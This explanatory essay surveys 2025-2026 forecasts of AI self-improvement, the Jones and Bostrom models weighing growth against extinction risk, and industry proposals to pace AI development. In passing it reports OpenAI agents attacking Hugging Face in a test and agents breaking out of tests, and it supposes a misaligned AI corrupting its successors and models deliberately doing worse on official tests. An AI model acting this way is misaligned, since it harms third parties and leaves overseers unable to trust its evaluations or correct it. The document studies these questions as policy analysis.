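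Musk went further in January 2026. An entrepreneur had written that he'd done more personal coding projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years, and Musk replied, "We have entered the Singularity." He seems to have meant accelerating change, though he didn't say so. Neither post includes a date or a measurable result, so no particular outcome would prove either one false. He had been more specific in April 2024, when he expected an AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year", or within two years. No such system existed two years later. Musk also has a business interest, because xAI needs investors and engineers who believe the stakes are enormous.

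Altman's essay is easier to test. He calls AI's help with AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", so he has an intelligence explosion in mind, but he expects the singularity to happen "bit by bit". He thought systems that could work out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and robots that could do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. The first prediction has arguably come true, because in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But both predictions could come true without a takeoff. His main claim would be false if AI progress soon nearly stopped, but he gave no deadline for judging that. Ten weeks before the essay, OpenAI had announced a funding round of up to 40 billion dollars.

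Google's leaders talked about recursive self-improvement (RSI) instead of the singularity. The Random Archivist, in *2027*, quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Brin described researchers and models working together on the next models. His claim would be false if newer models helped Google's researchers no more than older ones did. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai said on an earnings call that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases, and that he expected further acceleration over the next twelve months. He will have been wrong if Google is no faster in October 2027, though a company can release models more often just by making each update smaller. Investors want to hear that spending on data centres will pay off, but they can sue a company that misleads them, so Pichai's remark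 deserves a little more trust than a social-media post.

In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that people's actions over the next year would have great consequences. Outlook India reports that he was also worried about recursive self-improvement, so he too was talking about an intelligence explosion. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". Wang set no date either, but by that standard he will look wrong if people still beat every AI at some important kind of mental work in, say, 2029. His job is to build superintelligence, so he has a reason to say that it is close, though a warning about the danger is less obviously good for Meta's business.

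Klainerman takes the event horizon to mean a system that can improve itself without people, and he denies that anyone has built one. No public evidence from 2026 contradicts him. But if the singularity means only unusually fast technical change, it began well before 2025.

### Forecasts with a defined event

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a couple of years. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's dates earlier. The group forecasts two events. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. The second is AI that beats top human experts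 at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave odds on an AI system that could train a more powerful successor with no human involvement, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. In October he moved his forecast date forward, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026).

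The table also includes three larger groups. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
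| AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Apparently the same |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI trains a stronger successor with no human involvement | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
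| Jack Clark, October 2026 | "Full" recursive self-improvement becomes possible | More likely in 2027 (previously 2028) | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a short list of tests | August 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI, which passes a harder list | October 2032 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | It happens before 2100 |
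| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 | No major disruption to science |

Several of these dates fall within Vinge's window or close to Kurzweil's 2029, but they only weakly support either man's forecast because they are for different events.

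### Why the dates run from 2027 to 2050 and beyond

Much of the disagreement comes from defining the event differently. AI Impacts got dates 69 years apart by asking some researchers when machines could do every task and others when they could do every occupation, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The harder Metaculus question requires a system to assemble a model car from instructions, so it depends on robotics as well as thinking. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher years before any machine met that standard.

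Forecasts also depend on their conditions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of an event in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 30 percent chance that companies or governments slow down enough to prevent it. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 60, or 42 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 applies only if such an AI arrives before 2100, which its panel considered 80 percent likely. Someone who held both views would reach an overall probability of 50 percent when the conditional probability reached 62.5 percent, which is later than 2050.

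The rest of the gap comes from how much weight people give to the latest trends. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed answered when GPT-4 was a few months old, and the institute's panel answered six months before METR's report. The AI Futures Project wrote days after the report and calls it the biggest single reason it changed its mind.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

- Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line, with no further speed-up, puts the superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027.
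- Extending the growth in how much employees say AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Extending the growth in the share of work that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
- The group's full model, restricted to simulated futures that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of the methods depend on figures from one company. The last method also uses only a small part of the model. The group interprets METR's report to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November.

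After a surprise like that, either the model or the measurement could be wrong. Suppose the 4 percent was right, and METR would report such a speed-up 90 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. The report would then raise the chance that the speed-up was real to only about 27 percent. Lifland and colleagues mostly attribute the surprise to errors in their model, though they say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about where it went wrong. Their view is reasonable, because Anthropic has since accepted much the same account of its own pace.

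The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result and found it convincing, but he thought people were changing their forecasts too fast. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the METR report is evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence later often accept that AI will automate AI research. They doubt that superintelligence will soon follow, because an AI that is superb at AI research may still lack the data to become superb at medicine or management. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably caused part of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth only in the computing power used for training.

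In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reports that the length of real research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI, at 80 percent reliability, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Nearly all his data comes from companies other than Anthropic, which has published less detail, so the two sides are partly describing different companies. Anthropic may be well ahead, or task length and pace of progress may measure different things.

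Clark's revision has a narrower basis. He had expected AI to write good code before it showed good research judgement, but mathematical results that seemed creative and a test called TasteVal changed his mind. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) describes the test. A model gets one of eight set problems in AI development and proposes experiments, a standard coding program runs them, and the model interprets the results. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the human reference result with less than half the computing power.

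Models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025, a roughly tenfold gain by October. But the quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months, a gain of about 1.6 times over the same period. Clark emphasised the faster figure. The test also didn't require the models to choose which problem was worth studying, train a new AI or change themselves, so it left out much of the loop he was forecasting.

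Some people went further than either forecast. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes such short dates as outliers even among the people most worried about AI, who more often expect extreme risks in a few years. It also notes that this circle is small. Christiano, for example, is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR. Agreement among people who talk to one another every day is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

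### None of these events is a singularity

A superhuman AI researcher would start the self-improvement loop, but to keep it going, each successor would have to speed up research again despite limited chips and slow experiments. Clark's May forecast would come true if one system trained one better system, even if later gains shrank. Metaculus' tests don't include AI research, so a system could pass them all without helping to build its successor.

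The last three rows of the table are about machines that outperform human workers. An economy could automate all its office work and then grow at a high but steady rate. AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks comes closest to superintelligence, but human affairs would change beyond prediction only after people used it or it acted on its own.

The delay before widespread use could be long. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50 percent chance by 2034 of AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. It gives only a 25 percent chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than three years after that, and a 50 percent chance for less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to make a similar transition.

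AI Impacts did ask researchers directly about an intelligence explosion, though without requiring them to say when one would happen. Its survey presented the argument that, once AI did nearly all research, technical progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. A little over half of the respondents thought this had about an even chance or better of being broadly right.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

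Interviews can help explain disagreements that a survey only records. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. They asked the researchers how AI might automate AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and what evidence would change their minds.

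Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path of steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. In 16 interviews, people gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often a shortage of computing power. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

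Both groups have reasons to lean the way they do. Company researchers see unreleased models and remember confident objections that turned out to be wrong. But believers are more likely to join such companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics remember decades of broken promises in AI. One interviewee said that anyone at a university who talked about an intelligence explosion risked looking like a crackpot.

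The study can't show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14 percent took part, some of them because they had already written about self-improvement. One person sorted most of the answers into themes, and Claude helped with the figures. The interviews are also more than a year old, and both sides have seen a lot of new evidence since.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

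*AI 2027* is a good test case because its writers have graded it themselves. Its title is a little misleading. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median estimate had already moved to 2028, and others on the team expected it later.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that the world was moving at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By August, it had raised this to between 70 and 90 percent. Second Thoughts points out that the February figure mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data-centre construction, while AI's boost to workers' productivity was only 17 percent of what the group had predicted. In November, the group calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the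 scenario. Although the two measures are related but not the same, the part of the scenario that matters most for an intelligence explosion went from far behind to ahead in nine months, so either AI research changed very quickly or nobody can yet measure this reliably.

The group's dates have moved just as much. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the group's model predicted a nearly autonomous AI programmer in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. Less than a year later, Eli Lifland moved his fifty-fifty date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of the METR report, according to TheZvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. TheZvi thinks such a researcher is somewhat less than 50 percent likely in 2027. It is right to change a forecast after new evidence, but a date that shifts by three years largely because of one report could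 easily shift back after the next.

More cautious forecasters have made large errors too. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for machines that outdo people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

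People who follow AI closely have therefore predicted some things too early and others too late. Cautious forecasters were most clearly wrong about tests with definite answers, on which AI improved faster than they expected. That is a good reason to doubt 2050 as a date for a superhuman AI researcher, but a weaker reason to doubt it for an AI that beats professionals in every office job. Forecasters who predicted early dates were most clearly wrong about how much AI would help people at work, and the 2027 dates now depend on how much it does.

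One of the next forecasts to be tested is Anthropic's, which said in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, such a system would have to fully or almost fully automate both AI research and remote scientific work at most companies and laboratories in most fields. METR found that AI working alone at Anthropic was still well short of this in October 2026, so the forecast will be right only if AI closes the gap within months.

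## 2026: speed up or slow down?

Anthropic's forecast may still come true, but by September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to improve AI more slowly so that work on safety could catch up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He also gave one of the best reasons to hurry. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

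### The case for speed

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would soon end most disease, a year's delay could lead to nearly as many deaths as the Second World War. The investor Marc Andreessen made a harsh version of this argument in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, where he called it "a form of murder" when people die because someone prevented the AI that would have saved them.

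Andreessen assumed that the AI would work and wouldn't kill anyone itself. A regulator who requires a year of testing for a vaccine also delays its benefits, but an untested vaccine might do more harm than the disease. AI systems built only to design drugs might also bring many of the same cures without runaway self-improvement, which would reduce the loss from slowing down.

Faster growth is another reason to hurry. If incomes in a poor country grow by 2 percent a year, they will be about 1.8 times as high by the time a child born there today is 30. At 10 percent a year, they would be about 17 times as high.

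Rivalry is also a reason not to slow down. A careful company that stops for six months may fall behind a careless one, and Amodei argues that if democracies don't build the technology, authoritarian governments will have it to themselves. This is a good argument against one side slowing down for longer than its lead lasts, but a much weaker one against both sides slowing down together if each can check that the other is keeping its word.

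Developers also learn by watching people use their systems. Nobody could study how AI agents break out of a test until there were agents able to do it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". But he concludes that researchers need another year or two to study them before much stronger ones arrive.

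Finally, a pause might lead to a larger jump when it ends. Suppose the computing power companies use for their largest training runs normally quadruples each year. If a government bans larger runs for two years while factories keep making chips, the first run after the ban could be 16 times as large as the last one before it, and nobody would have experience with runs of intermediate size. A pause that also covered chip production would avoid much of this problem, but it would be harder to agree on.

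### The case for more time

Ord gives several reasons against pursuing recursive self-improvement, including that it would probably speed up the work that creates dangers more than the work that reduces them. If a laboratory builds a new model every month and outside testers need three months to examine one, each report will cover a model that the laboratory has already replaced three times.

Errors could also pass from one system to the next. An AI that didn't share its makers' aims could deliberately corrupt every successor it helped to build. Engineers who found a fault in the fifth generation might have to discard all five, because they couldn't tell which generation it began in.

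A faster pace also widens the lead of whoever is in front. If a company is six months ahead of its rival and AI makes both ten times faster, that six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old rate, perhaps enough for the leader to dominate its rivals for good.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in four years, the length of one American presidential term, AI went from barely producing a sensible line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

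Pausing AI development and continuing it both risk losses that nobody can undo. A government can end a pause that turns out to be a mistake, but it can't bring back the patients who died during it. Nor can it reverse extinction or easily recall an AI that has copied itself onto computers around the world. People often treat the fact that a pause can be ended as a decisive reason to wait, but the permanent losses on both sides have to be compared.

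### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, the economist behind the growth equation used in research on self-improving AI, tried to make that comparison in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposes that advanced AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction for every year people use it, and asks how long they should keep using it.

The answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with having more money. American estimates put a year of life at about 250,000 dollars, and average yearly consumption is about 40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. One more year of AI therefore costs 1 percent of six, or 6 percent of a year's consumption, and brings 10 percent more consumption. It is worth taking. In symbols, people should continue as long as:

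δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v(c) is the value of a year of life when consumption is c, measured in years of consumption. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them. They should stop when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. Economists describe this with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling someone's income makes an extra dollar worth half as much to them. If γ is 2, it makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much.

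| γ | Value of an extra dollar once income has doubled | How long to use the AI | Final income compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one half | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | one quarter | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | one eighth | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2% |

So people who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether to use the AI for 40 years or less than five. A small change in the facts matters just as much. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the first year's loss is 12 percent of a year's consumption and the gain is only 10 percent, so nobody should start, for any γ in the table. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, and no one can currently measure the risk precisely enough to choose between them.

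In a second version, people face the risk only once, when they switch the AI on. Jones asks how large a risk they should accept, including in a case where the singularity immediately makes everyone infinitely rich.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth, and death rates halve | Infinite income, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
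| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With γ at 2, infinite wealth adds surprisingly little to the value of a life. On Jones's scale, death scores 0 and an average American life today scores 6. Ten times the income raises the score to 6.9, and infinite income only to 7. Someone at 6 should therefore accept at most a one in seven chance of death, about 14 percent, to reach 7. The table's figure is half that because ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually bring people close to 7 without the gamble.

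Longer lives would raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth would. If AI also halved the yearly death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise to nearly 30 percent. The strongest case for speed is therefore medical and depends on AI extending lives dramatically.

The model leaves out a third choice, waiting while researchers make the AI safer. Jones acknowledges this, and his 2025 slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, list a later paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk. Judging by his own figures, the right amount may be large. If the life of a 40-year-old is worth 10 million dollars, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to her, or two and a half years of average consumption. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. He later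 found an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice in some cases.

### Bostrom and the people alive now

Waiting is the main subject of Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people now alive have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they would live about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives people more years on average when:

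(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

But people can also wait while safety work reduces the risk. If p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), the best waiting time is:

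t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

| Yearly fall in the risk from safety work | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If launching now carried a 50 percent risk, and that risk fell by a tenth each year, it would be about 19 percent after 9.4 years. By then, 21 percent of the people alive today would have died of other causes. A person's overall chance of reaching the new era would be about 64 percent, compared with 50 percent if the launch happened now. Waiting longer than 9.4 years would lower that chance, because the additional deaths would outweigh the gain in safety.

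Bostrom advises moving quickly until someone can build such a system, then pausing for a few months or years before putting it into full use. He expects safety work to progress fastest at that stage, because researchers can examine the real system. This is a good argument about when to pause, but it doesn't fit self-improvement very well, because a laboratory could already be using the unreleased system to build its successor. The pause would have to cover work inside the company.

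His numbers also depend heavily on how people value distant years. If each year counts 3 percent less than the one before, the 40 years people have now are worth about 18, and the 1,400 years only about 33. A 50 percent chance of 33 is worth less than a certain 18, so if safety work made no progress, people should never launch at a 50 percent risk. Without the discount, they should launch immediately. Discounting also explains most of the difference between Bostrom and Jones. With 1,400-year lives, infinite income and γ at 2, Jones's formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 50 percent, not 97.

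Jones and Bostrom differ more in whose lives they count. Jones includes people who will be born later, although he gives their welfare less weight the later it comes. Bostrom counts only people who already exist. Among them, the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, while healthy young people have less to lose by waiting. In 2003 Bostrom counted all possible future people and found that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. Counting different people led him to very different advice, and he says that the 2026 paper doesn't settle what is best overall.

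A heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation, but launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. Many people alive today also care about their grandchildren or humanity's survival, and extra years of life wouldn't make up for losing either. The mathematician Haggstrom, at 58, is old enough to gain from an early launch by Bostrom's reasoning, but he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

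Bostrom seems a little unsure how strongly to make this claim. In the working paper version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says it is "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the version posted on a forum, he says only that this is "plausible" and warns readers not to fixate on the numbers.

### From the 2023 letter to the White House accord

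The public dispute began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced such a pause. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Such a ban would not expire before anyone had learned anything, as a six-month pause could, but it could last forever, which is one of Bostrom's main worries about pauses.

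By 2026, people inside the AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors and because, in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

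Amodei didn't ask anyone to stop training models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of its own employees, so that they can check its training and safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
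3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. That might protect people from misuse, but it would not slow the self-improvement loop, which runs on models the public never sees.

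That September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Such delays leave each company to judge its own risks, whereas Amodei wanted shared limits because he thought competition would make each company less cautious.

Donald Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut it out of decisions about the technology. The accusation had some basis, because Amodei wanted to keep limiting China's access to advanced chips and argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. Chinese leaders could reasonably doubt an agreement meant to keep them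 behind.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord, according to the Associated Press. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, and auditing a company's controls doesn't limit how fast the company may improve its models.

### Promises and practice

Less than two months after Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down, METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled. The finding doesn't prove that he broke a promise, though the contrast looks bad. METR compared the year up to October 2026 with an earlier period, so only the last seven weeks of its evidence came after the essay. Amodei had also asked for coordinated limits and hadn't offered to slow Anthropic alone.

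The finding does show that a call to slow down achieves little without an agreement. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the tension between warning about the race and raising money to compete in it. The METR project can't count as keeping the promise about evaluators. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the project had begun well before the essay and was separate from the new commitment.

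In November, Amodei (2026) turned from voluntary steps to laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that the danger depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and isn't a fixed probability like a roll of "grim cosmic dice". According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, one of Amodei's five principles for legislation is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

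On 2 December, thezvi replied that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to superintelligence, even if it also encourages them to copy its safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate. Slowing down for a year or two may be enough if Amodei is right that careful work can make the risks very small. If thezvi is right, the extra time would help only if companies also did something very different with it.

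That is mainly a disagreement about facts, as are the disputes about whether China would keep to an agreement, how soon AI would cure diseases, and whether a pause would lead to a larger jump, and experience could settle at least some of them. But more evidence won't settle how much a year of life in the 2100s is worth compared with one now, whether people who don't yet exist count equally, or whether a majority may risk the lives of those who object. Someone who says "the benefits outweigh the risks" has usually taken a position on both the facts and these questions of value.

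### What a speed limit would have to measure

Ord mentions possible restrictions such as limits on how much capability may rise in a month, mandatory pauses at set capability levels, and bans on some methods of self-improvement. A regulator needs something to measure in order to enforce any of these.

Test scores, the obvious measure, aren't precise enough to enforce a limit on the pace of AI progress. Suppose a law allowed companies to improve their models at no more than twice the pace of 2024 and 2025. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is just under that limit, but the margin of error extends well above it, so a court couldn't tell whether the company had broken the law. A company could also make its models do worse on the official tests without making them any less useful for research.

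Computing power is much easier to count. But better software gets more out of the same chips, so limiting computing power would slow the loop without reliably stopping it.

A regulator could instead set a minimum time between finishing a model and letting it work on its successor, and require companies to report their generation times. Evaluators inside a company could check this from its records. A three-month minimum would allow at most four generations a year. The rule would also need some limit on the size of each step, because four doublings of a model's ability give a 16-fold gain, and four tenfold steps give a 10,000-fold gain.

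Any measure would have to cover unreleased models and show how much of the research is done by AI. Evaluators would also need the right to publish what they find. If companies can redact those findings as heavily as Anthropic redacted METR's, lawmakers won't be able to tell whether anyone is obeying the limit.
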